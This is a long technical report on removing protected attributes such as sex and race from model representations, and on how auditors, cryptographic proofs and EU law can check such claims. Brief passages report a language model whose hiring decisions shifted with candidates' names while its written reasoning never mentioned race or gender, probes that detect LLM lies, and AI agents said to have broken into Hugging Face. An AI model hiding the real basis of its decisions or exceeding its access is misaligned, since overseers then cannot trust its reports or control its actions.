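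To measure how easily a probe can extract gender, the study trained it on growing portions of the data and tested it on the rest each time. A probe that predicts well after few examples gets a high compression score. To measure bias, the study calculated how much more often the model correctly predicted women's professions than men's in each profession, and correlated this gap with the profession's share of women. A correlation near 1 means that the model does better on women in mostly female professions and on men in mostly male ones.

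| Training data | Compression of gender | Correlation, original last layer | Correlation, retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Before retraining, the extractability of the protected attribute was a poor guide to how biased a model's predictions were. Scrubbing cut compression, the measure of extractability, by more than half, but barely changed the correlation used to measure bias. Subsampling had the opposite effect, more than halving the correlation with little change in compression. Across all the models, compression accounted for less than 5% of the variation in the correlation.

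The result was different on a second task, in which the model had to work out whom a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was busy." Compression accounted for 82% of the variation in bias, measured as the difference in accuracy between sentences that fit a gender stereotype and sentences that contradict it. But the researchers compared only four kinds of training data, each with many random starting points, so the high figure may mostly reflect differences between a few clusters of models.

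### The retraining test

The last column of the table comes from a test that any developer can copy. Orgad and colleagues froze each trained language model and replaced its final classification layer with one trained on the original, unbalanced biographies. The subsampled model's correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.70, so most of the improvement had been in the layer they replaced. They also trained a final layer on subsampled biographies using the released version of RoBERTa, which they kept frozen. The correlation was just 0.15, even though the representation had not changed.

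The result depends on the retraining data. A new layer trained on balanced biographies might have kept the correlation low, so the platform should retrain on data that resemble its customers' hiring records.

Retraining did not bring back every kind of bias. One measure compares how often the model chooses the correct profession for women and for men. On this measure, the subsampled model scored 1.32 after retraining, close to its earlier 1.22 and far below the ordinary model's 9.70. Compression became more informative about most of the other measures, accounting for 30% of the variation in the correlation after retraining, up from 5%.

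Other internal measures did worse than compression. A score based on the distances between words, adapted from the WEAT for language models, could not distinguish the profession models. *How Far Can It Go?* (Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues, 2023) applied two common bias scores to language models that had been debiased before training for a task. One debiasing method improved the first score and worsened the second, and another did the reverse. A probe showed that the models still contained significant gender information, and no method used alone consistently changed bias in the later task.

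### Equal representations and unequal errors

These experiments concern incomplete removal. Parikh and colleagues argue that even successful removal can create new bias, because it forces equal decision rates on groups that may differ in the outcome being predicted.

Suppose that 100 women and 100 men apply through the platform, and that 20 of the women and 60 of the men are suitable for a job. If the lists are independent of sex, every employer invites women and men at the same rate, say 40 of each. Even an employer who chooses as well as this constraint allows must make mistakes:

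| | Suitable and invited | Unsuitable and invited | Suitable and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 20 of 20 | 20 of 80 | 0 |
| Men | 40 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 20 |

Every suitable woman gets an invitation, but only two thirds of the suitable men do. A quarter of the unsuitable women also get one, while none of the unsuitable men do. The demographic parity gap is zero because women and men get invitations at the same overall rate, but equalized odds fails because the rates differ between suitable women and suitable men, and between unsuitable women and unsuitable men.

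The number of mistakes has a lower limit. If both groups have the same invitation rate d, the error rate in each group is at least the distance between d and the share of suitable people in that group. Adding the two distances gives

error rate among women + error rate among men ≥ | share of women suitable − share of men suitable |

In the example, both sides equal 0.40. An employer could move the errors from one group to the other but could not reduce their sum.

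To test this argument, Parikh and colleagues used fair normalizing flows, a method that matches the groups' distributions of representations. One version matches them over the whole population, and another only among people with the same task label. The researchers removed half of the positive examples from the group with the lower rate of positives, which widened the difference between the groups' rates. The protected attribute was sex in five of the tasks, race in the reoffending task and the size of the Black population in the task about communities' crime rates.

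| Task | Parity gap, untreated | Parity gap, matched overall | Equalized odds gap, untreated | Equalized odds gap, matched overall | Equalized odds gap, matched within labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level occupation (Dutch census) | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| High income (US census) | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| High crime rate (US communities) | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
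| Credit default (Taiwan) | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Reoffending (US) | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Edema (chest X-rays) | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Enlarged heart (chest X-rays) | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The effect is clearest in the Dutch data. Matching the groups overall almost eliminated the parity gap, but the equalized odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31. The AUROC for predicting occupation fell from 0.90 to 0.71. The difference between the groups in how often a positive prediction was correct also rose, from 27 to 63 percentage points.

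The equalized odds gap grew in four of the seven tasks and shrank in three. This is compatible with the theory, which rules out equalized odds for useful predictions under full independence but does not imply that the untreated model was any better. Removal was incomplete on the X-rays, where probes still predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.64. The results support the claim that removal can create new bias, but they do not support the stronger claim that it usually does.

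The size of the harm also depends on the cut-off for a positive decision. In the US census data, the equalized odds gap of 0.40 was measured at a cut-off chosen to balance the two kinds of error. At the standard cut-off of 0.5, the gap was 0.06 because the model gave few people a positive decision. In the Dutch data, the gap at 0.5 was still 0.22.

Matching within labels looks much better in the table, and it lowered the AUROC for the task by at most 0.03. But individual runs listed in the paper's appendix contradict some of these figures. For US incomes, the equalized odds gap is 0.08 in the table but 0.41 to 0.48 in the individual runs. This discrepancy affects part of the case for matching within labels, but not the case against overall matching.

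All of this assumes the labels are right. If they record biased callbacks, some of the decisions counted as errors under equal invitation rates may correct that bias.

### Small gaps while sex remains readable

Conversely, in the same paper's adversarial training experiment on chest X-rays, decisions were nearly equal between the sexes even though sex remained almost fully readable. Averaged over the runs, the edema model had a parity gap of 0.069 and an equalized odds gap of 0.033. For an enlarged heart, the gaps were 0.054 and 0.037.

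Parikh and colleagues warn that such gaps can shrink because a model has become useless, since a model that gives everyone the same answer has no gap. That did not happen here, as the AUROC for both diseases was still 0.84. The disease classifiers relied little on the information about sex, which a different classifier could still use.

### Editing a language model that screens résumés

Language models often make decisions directly from text, with no separate classifier for a developer to retrain. Karvonen and Marks tested such decisions with 111 real IT résumés. They gave each model the same résumé under different names and pronouns and asked whether to interview the candidate. Any consistent difference in the answers therefore came from the race or gender the name suggested. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias.

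In a simple version of the test, interview rates differed by about two percentage points or less. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, the rates differed by up to 12 points, favoring Black candidates over white candidates and women over men. When the description was Meta's, three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points.

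In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the name and pronouns changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

For four open models, Karvonen and Marks edited the internal representations. They used a separate set of synthetic scenarios to find a direction u for race and another for gender, based on the difference between the two groups' means. They then moved every representation v to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

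v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here u has length 1 and b is the midpoint. The edit applies to every word at every layer. It reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to below 1. It also worked when the name was missing and only the candidate's college suggested their race (for example, Howard or Morehouse versus Georgetown or Emory).

The edit also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points. With realistic prompts, the share of candidates that the model Gemma-3 12B would interview rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, while for Mistral Small it fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias. That cannot fully explain Gemma's 13.5-point rise, because raising one group by 12 points to match the other raises the average by only 6. An employer would therefore need to check how many people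 the edited model accepts as well as the gap between groups.

Karvonen and Marks did not report a probe for race or gender on the edited representations, so their results do not show how much of that information was left. The formula suggests that even a linear probe might find some. Before computing u, they divided each number in the difference between the groups' means by its standard deviation, so u generally points in a slightly different direction from the difference. Suppose the means differ by (1, 1) and the second number has twice the standard deviation of the first. After the edit, the means still differ by (−0.2, 0.4), but linear guardedness requires them to be equal.

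### The same leakage with opposite decisions

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, compared two edits that differ only in what they replace race with. They gave the small model Gemma 2B fictional university and job applicants with names typical of Asian, Black, Latino or white Americans. To score bias, they took the standard deviation of the yes-or-no decisions for the same qualifications under the four kinds of name, averaged it over applicants and multiplied by 100, which gives a score from 0 to 50.

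They first searched for the part of the representation that carries race. The search looks for a set of directions with a particular effect. If we take one applicant's values along these directions and give them to another, the decision should change just as it would if we had swapped the names. The best set had 500 of the 2,048 dimensions and predicted the effect of a swap in about 85% of cases. With P as the projection onto those directions, the two edits to a representation h are

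averaging: h′ = h − Ph + (average of Ph over a batch of applicants)

projection: h′ = h − Ph

| Edit | Admissions: bias score | Admissions: accepted | Hiring: bias score | Hiring: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 | 55% | 8.55 | 64% |
| Averaging | 5.75 | 60% | 5.31 | 67% |
| Projection | 2.60 | 63% | 0.00 | 0% |
| Projection of 500 random directions | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 | 0% |

Averaging reduced bias in both tasks. Projection reduced it further in admissions, but in hiring it made the model reject everyone. This produced a bias score of zero, which would look perfect to an auditor who did not check how many people the model had accepted.

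A leakage test at the edited layer could not have distinguished averaging from projection. Within a batch, both edits replace the race part of the representation with a constant, so their outputs differ only by a fixed shift, and a suitable probe would predict race equally well from either. But projection can push representations far outside the range that the rest of the model learned to work with, while averaging keeps them near it.

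The edits only partly carried over to new settings. Averaging along directions found in the admissions task lowered the bias score in hiring from 7.28 to 2.67, with little change in acceptance. But when Nguyen and Tan presented the same admissions profiles as a bulleted list, averaging cut the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. When the profile stated the applicant's race, averaging reduced the bias score from 22.32 to 4.83, but replacing the whole representation with its average reduced it almost as much, to 5.05. With a second model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, averaging lowered the bias score by about a third in admissions and failed in hiring.

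Karvonen and Marks had more success transferring their directions from synthetic scenarios to real résumés. Their models were larger, and they edited one direction per attribute in every layer, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited 500 directions in one layer. The two studies do not show which of these differences mattered. A developer who changes the model, the task or even the layout of the prompt should therefore test the decisions again.

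### A model that overlooks race

There is also evidence that a language model can produce more stereotypes when it represents race less. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed with statements linking "black" to negative words, guilt or weapons. Implicit prompts asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet".

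| Llama 3 70B | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the explicit stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Made the stereotyped pairing (50% is unbiased) | 64.1% | 91.4% |

The researchers argue that the aligned model treats "black" and "white" in the pairing task as colors, so its learned caution about race does not take effect. When they used names associated with Black and white Americans instead, only 38.5% of the pairings were stereotyped. When the prompt made clear that the words meant colors, 93.6% were, about the same as in the ambiguous version.

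They examined the mechanism in the smaller Llama 3 8B by copying the internal representation of "black" or "white" from a pairing prompt into a question about whether a masked word refers to race or color. In the aligned model, this raised the probability of "color" by 0.188 more than that of "race". In the model before alignment, the two probabilities changed by almost the same amount.

If the bias arises because the model fails to represent race, adding race to its representations should reduce the bias. Inserting representations taken from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced stereotyped pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Further training on 431 examples that treat the words as racial terms reduced them to 42.4%. The insertion is a better test of this explanation, because the training examples also discussed racial disparities and may have taught the model to avoid stereotypes directly.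 But the insertion had a smaller effect and left the rate of stereotyped pairings well above 50%.

The experiment covers two ambiguous words in one family of models, and associations with the color black may not be associations with people. Alignment is also not a removal step, and it changes much more than the representation of race. Given the 38.5% for names, the problem may not arise with résumés, where names are a common cue. Sun and colleagues give a good reason not to assume that a language model which represents race less will also be fairer, but they did not test the effect of removing race from lists that a separate classifier uses.

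### Is removal the right aim?

Researchers disagree about whether developers should try to remove protected attributes. Some argue that auditors should judge a system's decisions, because those are what help or harm people. Parikh and colleagues call independence neither desirable nor sufficient for fairness, and recommend keeping as much demographic information as is needed for accurate, robust and fair prediction. They think removal can be appropriate when the groups have similar rates of the outcome, or when labels for the task are unavailable.

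This side can also point out that a developer who wants equal decision rates does not need to change the representation. On the Dutch data, Parikh and colleagues adjusted only the final risk score so that women and men had the same distribution of scores. The parity gap fell to 0.006, about the same as after matching the whole representation, but the task AUROC was 0.81 instead of 0.71. The equalized odds gap was still 0.26, so adjusting only the score did not avoid the conflict between parity and equalized odds.

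Others argue that a representation many people will reuse needs its own test, because nobody can check decisions that have not been made yet. Orgad and colleagues warn that a debiased language model may carry its bias into a new task. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found that bias also persists when users adapt a model by prompting. They measured how much more often a model chose each of 40 occupations when a sentence contained "he" instead of "she", first when it continued plain text and then when it answered questions. The correlation between the two sets of measurements was at least 0.94 for every model.

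Prompting reduced the size of the bias in some models. In Llama 3 70B, the average difference fell from 22% to 10%. But the pattern across occupations persisted, so a customer could have predicted which occupations would be affected. This supports testing a model before reusing it. However, Sivakumar and colleagues measured the model's outputs, not what a probe could find in its representations.

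Each side's evidence shows a weakness in the test the other side prefers. In the résumé experiments, a good result on a decision test did not hold once a paragraph about company culture was added. The profession models show that a leakage test can be a poor guide to a particular classifier's bias. The right test for an audit depends on who can use the representation and for what purpose.

| Deployment | Main evidence | Reason |
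|---|---|---|
| A hospital runs one disease detector and keeps the representations to itself | Error rates for women and men at the cut-off in use | Nobody else can train a classifier on the representations |
| A platform sells lists to many employers | Leakage tests, plus retraining tests on several realistic tasks | Each employer trains its own classifier, and some may want to discriminate |
| Employers write their own prompts for a language model | Decisions under many realistic prompts, repeated after each update | Small changes to the prompt can bring bias back |
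| An organization shares lists and has promised to keep the attribute private | Leakage tests, including tests among people with the same label | Revealing the attribute does harm even if no decision changes |

The two positions conflict most in the second case if suitability differs between women and men in the records. Strong removal would protect applicants from an employer who wants to discriminate, but it would also make an honest employer's predictions less accurate and could make its errors less equal. No leakage or decision test can determine how much of one harm to accept to prevent the other.

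The platform can avoid part of this choice by keeping the lists and giving each employer only a score for a stated job. It could then test the error rates for each job and adjust the scores where necessary, as the hospital can with its detector. Employers could no longer use the lists for other purposes, and the platform would have to run a test for each new kind of job.

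## What an auditor must be able to see

If a platform sells its lists, an employer that knows its applicants' sex can train a probe to test whether the lists reveal it. If the platform keeps the lists and sells only scores, outsiders can't run this test, even though the lists may still reveal sex to the platform's own staff or to whoever builds its next product. Whether anyone can check a removal claim therefore depends on what the developer lets an auditor see.

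### Matching access to claims

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access to an AI system. With black-box access, an auditor chooses inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the numbers one layer computes. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the whole model, including its weights, and train it further. Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's test results.

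Auditing a removal step requires access to both the representations inside the model and the data used for the removal step, which are outside it.

| What the auditor receives | What the auditor can test | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions or scores, with each person's Z | The decision claim, for the rule that produced these decisions | Whether the lists reveal Z |
| Lists before and after removal, with Z | The score, probe and independence claims; the share of leakage left; the damage to other information | Whether the developer fitted the step on the people in the test |
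| The removal step's parameters and fitting data | Whether a formal guarantee holds, whether anyone can reverse the step, how it works on new people | What later layers or new classifiers do with the lists |
| The full model, with the right to retrain it | Whether later layers restore Z, whether retraining brings bias back, whether results vary between training runs | Whether an untried probe would succeed |

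An auditor can refute a removal claim from decisions alone if the score depends only on the treated representation and predicts sex better than chance, because the representation must then reveal sex too. Nearly equal decisions don't prove removal, however, since probes may still predict sex from the representations, as they did in the chest X-ray experiment by Parikh and colleagues.

For the second row, an interface that turns any résumé into a treated list is more useful than a fixed file, because the auditor can submit the same résumé under a woman's name and a man's name and compare the results. The auditor can also request the same person's list many times and average the results, which exposes removal steps that only add noise.

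With the removal step's parameters and fitting data, the auditor can check the developer's calculations. For LEACE, the auditor can recompute the transformation, confirm that it makes the group means equal on the fitting data, and then test it on applicants who were not in those data.

The right to retrain matters most when other people will build on the model. To show that bias returned with a new final layer, Orgad and colleagues had to freeze the language model and train that layer themselves.

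### Why outputs are not enough

Casper and colleagues give several reasons an auditor should not rely on outputs. A system has too many possible inputs to test them all, so queries can reveal failures but cannot rule them out. The result also depends on which inputs the auditor chooses. A system with biased reasoning may still pass a simple statistical test for discrimination. A developer who knows the test cases can also correct the outputs for those cases without fixing the cause.

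One of their examples comes close to a removal audit. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a language model panders to its users' politics. With access only to outputs, the auditor has to try many conversations and look for differences. If a classifier can't predict from the model's internal representations whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the model won't pander. The comparison is sound, but the strength of the evidence depends on the classifier. A linear probe's failure would be weak evidence, as the LEACE experiments on photographs showed. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for reading internal representations are imperfect.

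### How much access, data and computing power

Auditors sometimes need data or compute more than they need further access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured the value of all three by training probes on three audit tasks. They varied how much of the model each probe had access to, how many queries it could use and how many parameters it had.

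The first task was to estimate a classifier's demographic parity gap. The second was to detect when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Both tasks used more than a thousand small classifiers with five input features. The third was to detect lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

| Task and measure | More queries | Larger probe | More of the model visible |
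|---|---|---|---|
| Parity gap: average error | 0.04 to 0.10 lower | 0.02 to 0.10 lower | 0.01 to 0.03 lower |
| Swapped answers: AUROC | Higher, up to about 100 queries per model | Little change | From 0.50 with predictions only to about 0.69 on average |
| Lies: AUROC | 0.17 higher without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | At most 0.035 higher | 0.13 higher with the last hidden layer, then 0.01 or less per layer |

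A parity gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who can see the outputs mainly needs more of them. A yes-or-no answer doesn't reveal which input produced it, so on the second task the probe did no better than chance, regardless of data or computing power, until it could see more than the answer. On the third task, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.90 for 3,000 transcripts without one.

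Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies can sometimes trade one resource for another. For example, a company that refuses to reveal its model's internals could offer more queries instead. This trade is reasonable for a claim about decisions, but it doesn't work for a claim about a representation. In the toy platform from the first section, an auditor who saw only the first number in each list could collect a million of them and learn nothing about any person's sex.

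None of the three tasks is a leakage test, so the quantities don't carry over directly to removal audits. The paper's contour plots also show the best of 64 runs, chosen on the test data, a choice a real auditor could not make. Access to a model's internals doesn't ensure that a test will work under new conditions. Even with full access and the most data, the lie detectors' average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on to 0.67 on other kinds.

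### Trade secrets, privacy and security

Developers give three main reasons for limiting access: the model and its training data are trade secrets, the data contain personal information, and people could misuse a leaked model. These risks are real. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders with only ordinary query access have reconstructed features of a model, extracted training data and trained imitations. Some developers also argue that auditors don't need to look inside the model. Casper and colleagues cite Google's 2021 statement to the European Union that there would always be better methods than direct access to source code, and call the claim unsubstantiated.

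A removal audit raises its own privacy problems. The untreated lists reveal sex better than the treated ones, and the auditor needs a record of each person's sex to test either. A successful probe can also be used to infer sex from other people's lists, so the audit contract should specify who may keep it.

Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard:

- **Technical.** The auditor runs tests through an interface that never releases the model's weights. In one version, the developer supplies mock versions of the model and data, the auditor writes the tests on those, and the developer runs them on the real ones.
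- **Physical.** The auditor works at the developer's site in a secure room. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities in this way.
- **Legal.** Contracts impose confidentiality, and rules on conflicts of interest prevent auditors from profiting from what they learn. Financial auditors already work under such rules.

An auditor's interface needs careful design, because some combinations of internal numbers would let the auditor reconstruct the model's weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure in which the developer can object to a particular request and someone else decides whether to allow it. They also point out that employees may be a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors, since AI companies regularly hire from one another.

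On-site access can still be narrow. According to Goyal and colleagues, after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

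The trade-secret objection is weak for a platform that sells its lists, because every customer already has the treated lists. It is stronger for the encoder's weights and the fitting data, and for a company that never releases representations. In those cases, the platform could run the auditor's probes on its own computers and return only the scores, but the auditor would then have to trust that the platform had used the real lists.

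### Checking that the audited model is the deployed one

A developer who controls the audit interface could connect it to a different model from the one its customers use. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026) proves that an auditor who sees only that interface's decisions cannot detect the substitution if the decisions pass the fairness test. More queries don't help. The auditor needs a second source that the developer does not prepare for audits, such as the public interface.

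Their two-source audit works as follows:

1. The auditor sends test cases to the audit interface and measures fairness from the answers.
2. The auditor collects decisions on some of these cases from the second source.
3. The auditor matches the two sets and counts the disagreements.
4. If there are more disagreements than honest matching errors would explain, the auditor reports a manipulated interface. This is a separate finding from unfairness.

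Matching errors arise because the sources record different things. An audit interface for a hiring tool might have a field for gender, while the public form accepts only a résumé, so the auditor has to infer gender from first names. In the experiment, a rule based on the last letter of French names was right 94.2% of the time, so 127 cross-checks of an honest developer would produce about 7 disagreements, and seldom more than 12.

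The researchers simulated such an audit on US census data. The real model accepted women at 0.24 times the rate of men, below the required ratio of 0.80. To appear fair, the audit interface had to falsely accept about 32% of the women the real model rejected. With 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries and a 5% risk of a false accusation, the auditor detected the deception 70% of the time.

That figure is a poor basis for planning an audit. The paper's formula gives almost 100% for the same inputs, so the result seems to depend on details of the simulation. The paper also reports 100% detection with about 340 cross-checks, but describes this as 90% of the 750 queries, which would be 675. Queries used for cross-checking can't also be used to measure fairness, so better detection makes the fairness estimate less precise.

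Two conditions matter more than the exact numbers. The developer must not be able to recognize the auditor at the second source. The auditor must also estimate the matching error from independent data, such as a census. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a developer who supplies this estimate can set it high enough to hide any manipulation.

The method should work better for lists than for decisions. An auditor could ask several employers for the lists they received and compare them with the lists the platform provides for the same applicants. If the removal step uses no randomness, the two sets should be identical, so even one difference would need an explanation. One innocent explanation is that the platform has updated its encoder, but the auditor can check this only if the platform records which version produced each list.

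### Proving fairness without revealing the model

Cryptography can also connect the audited model to the deployed one. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. It usually starts with a commitment, a code that the owner computes from the data. The code reveals nothing about the data, but the owner cannot later change the data without detection.

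Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, use these tools to certify that a company's decisions stay below a chosen fairness gap. The procedure has three phases:

1. **Certification.** The company commits to its model and to a test dataset. It then proves that the model's demographic parity gap on that dataset is below the threshold.
2. **Answering customers.** The customer and the company sign each query and answer. The customer sends the auditor a code computed from both, which doesn't reveal either.
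3. **Audit.** The company proves that the gap over all recorded queries is below the threshold. The auditor then picks a random sample from each group, and the company proves that the committed model produced each sampled answer and that each record matches the customer's code.

The sample is enough because a company has to alter many records to shift the gap. If cheating changes the measured gap by ε and the auditor checks ν queries from each group,

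probability of catching it ≥ 1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

With 3,800 queries from each group, a company that shifted the gap by 0.01 would have less than a one in 100 million chance of escaping detection. A company that shifted it by 0.0025 would have at most a 0.9% chance.

For logistic regression on a laptop, certification took 10 to 157 seconds, each customer query took about 0.23 seconds, and the audit of 7,600 queries took about 5,000 seconds. Large models take much longer. Franzese and colleagues estimate a total of about 10 million seconds, or 115 days, for an image network with 42.5 million parameters and a million customer queries.

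Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRZK*, avoid this cost by not running the model on any data. Their system, FairZK, needs only the secret weights and two public statistics for each input feature, which might come from a census. These are δ, the difference between the two groups' averages, and Δ, the largest distance between any person and the average of that person's group. For a logistic regression with weights w, the owner commits to the weights and proves the value of

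score = 0.25 × |Σ wδ| + 0.5 × Σ |w|Δ

The demographic parity gap, measured on predicted probabilities, cannot exceed this score. For a neural network, the proof applies a similar bound layer by layer. FairZK produced a proof for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds.

The score is fast to compute, but it is a very loose bound on the gap. Suppose a model has one feature with a weight of 2, the group averages differ by 0.1, and the most unusual person is 3 away from the group's average. The first term is 0.05 and the second is 3, so the score is 3.05, although no gap can be larger than 1. In the experiments, a logistic regression with a gap of 0.192 had a score of 10.32. Zhang and colleagues accept that their scores are loose and suggest using them to compare models with the same architecture. Even this does not always work well. Two networks trained on the same census data had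 gaps of 0.095 and 0.007, but their scores were 56.99 and 54.79.

Each system certifies a fairness measure for one classifier but does not prove that a representation has lost the protected attribute, Z. The representations inside that classifier may reveal Z completely. OATH relies on Z to set a different cut-off for each group, which makes decisions fairer. It also assumes that customers report their own data truthfully and that no two parties collude.

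In principle, a platform could use the same cryptography to prove its leakage measurements. Franzese and colleagues note that a zero-knowledge proof can exist for any computable function. A probe's AUROC on committed lists, the difference between the group means, and the count of women and men in each of FARE's cells are all computable. A platform could therefore prove that a named probe had failed to recover the protected attribute without showing anyone the lists. This would rule out false reporting, but a stronger probe might still recover the attribute.

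### A record that lets a stranger repeat the audit

Access is useful only if the auditor knows what to test. For each removal step, the platform should keep a record complete enough that someone who has never spoken to its developers could repeat the step. The entries below are invented.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | No logistic regression, tree ensemble or neural network predicts sex from the treated lists of American applicants with an AUROC above 0.55 |
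| Attribute and label source | Female or male, from applicants' own answers on a voluntary form, which 62% completed |
| Version | Encoder 4.1 and removal step 2.3, with a commitment to each file; the step acts on the final list of 768 numbers |
| Fitting data | 100,000 applicants from January to June 2026, 48% of them women |
| Probes tried | Six types, 20 settings each, five random starts, trained on 20,000 other applicants; failed training runs included |
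| Controls | AUROC of 0.96 on untreated lists; 97.5th percentile of 0.52 with shuffled labels |
| Results | 0.53 overall, with an interval from 0.52 to 0.54 |
| Results by group | 0.52 among engineers, 0.61 among nurses, with the number of women and men in each |
| Other information lost | Accuracy of predicting each main skill before and after removal, separately for women and men |
| Conditions for a new test | Any change to the encoder or the step, a new country, a clear shift in the group means, or twelve months |

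The auditor needs to know where the labels came from, because people who skip a voluntary form may differ from those who complete it, and the result may not hold for the 38% who skipped it. The auditor also needs the full list of probes to check for selective reporting, since the best-looking result alone doesn't show whether the platform tried one probe or a hundred. The platform should also deposit the claim and the planned tests with an outsider before it sees any results.

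In the example, the claim holds for applicants as a whole, but the lists still reveal the sex of nurses. A hospital that uses the platform only to recruit nurses could not learn this from an overall score. The conditions for a new test should be measurable, so that the platform cannot decide after a change that the old result still applies. Comparing the group means of new lists each month takes little effort and gives an early warning, though it misses nonlinear leaks.

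One of the two existing kinds of document that overlap with this record is the model card, a short description of a model for its users. Casper and colleagues rate such high-level details as less informative than full documentation of training and testing. A model card that said only "gender information removed" would not describe any procedure an auditor could repeat.

An audit card describes the audit itself. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that it report the auditor's identity, the scope of the evaluation, the methods, the auditor's resources and access, the integrity of the process, and how others reviewed the work. Most existing evaluation reports omit important parts of this information, including the auditor's background, conflicts of interest and type of access to the model.

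The removal record covers scope and methods in more detail than an audit card but leaves out who did the testing. Since developers can make their own tests look good in several ways, the platform should add the tester's identity, financial ties and level of access to the record, and name anyone who checked the results.

The platform can publish the record without publishing anyone's résumé or sex. To repeat the original test exactly, an outsider would need the same people's lists and labels, which the platform could make available in a secure room for as long as it may legally keep them. A second auditor could also repeat the recorded procedure on new applicants. This would test the claim better, because neither the removal step nor the first auditor's probes would have used those applicants' data.

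## What laws and standards require to be shown

None of the laws discussed below requires a developer to show that a representation no longer reveals a protected attribute. The EU AI Act requires providers of some systems to look for bias in their data and act on what they find, while the American laws concern decisions and disclosures. A developer may still need a leakage test to support what it tells regulators and customers, but European rules on sensitive data can make that test hard to repeat.

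### Bias in the data

The AI Act places most of its duties on the provider. This is the organization that develops a system or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organization that uses the system. The duties are strictest for high-risk systems, which include those used for recruitment.

Article 10(2)(f) of the EU AI Act requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Point (g) requires "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" such biases. Neither point mentions representations or leakage tests, and neither sets a threshold. Measures could include removing a protected attribute from a representation or collecting more data on an underrepresented group.

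Van Bekkum's *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (2025) points out that the Act does not define bias. The Act also barely addresses biased outputs. According to *It's complicated. The relationship of algorithmic fairness and non-discrimination provisions* (2025), Article 15(4) covers them only in feedback loops, where a system keeps learning after its release and its outputs influence its later inputs.

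Article 10 can still lead a provider to a leakage test, because looking for bias in data includes looking for proxies. In Van Bekkum's example, an agency pays larger grants to students who live away from home, and looks for fraud using a student's type of education, age and distance from the parents' house. To check whether these factors stand in for ethnicity, the agency can try to predict ethnicity from them, which is a leakage test on three variables instead of several hundred. The example is based on a real Dutch audit, in which the auditors lacked sensitive data and could test only for bias against groups outside the legally protected categories.

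Article 10 may also apply to the recruitment platform's customers. An employer that trains its own classifier on the platform's lists is probably the provider of that classifier, and the lists are its training data. The employer would then have to examine them for bias, although only the platform knows how the removal step works. Article 25(4) requires a provider and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, added fines for breaching this duty. The agreement could sensibly include leakage results, but the employer would have to ask for them because Article 25(4) does not list them. The duty does not cover most components that a supplier publishes under a free and open-source license.

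### What the documentation has to demonstrate

Under Article 11 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include dated and signed test reports and the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts, but not leakage tests. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

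The provider must therefore show that it examined its data and took appropriate measures, but not that the attribute is gone. If it lists a removal step among those measures, its documentation needs to include some evidence that the step works. A lower bias score would be weak evidence, for the reasons given in earlier sections, but no provision rules it out.

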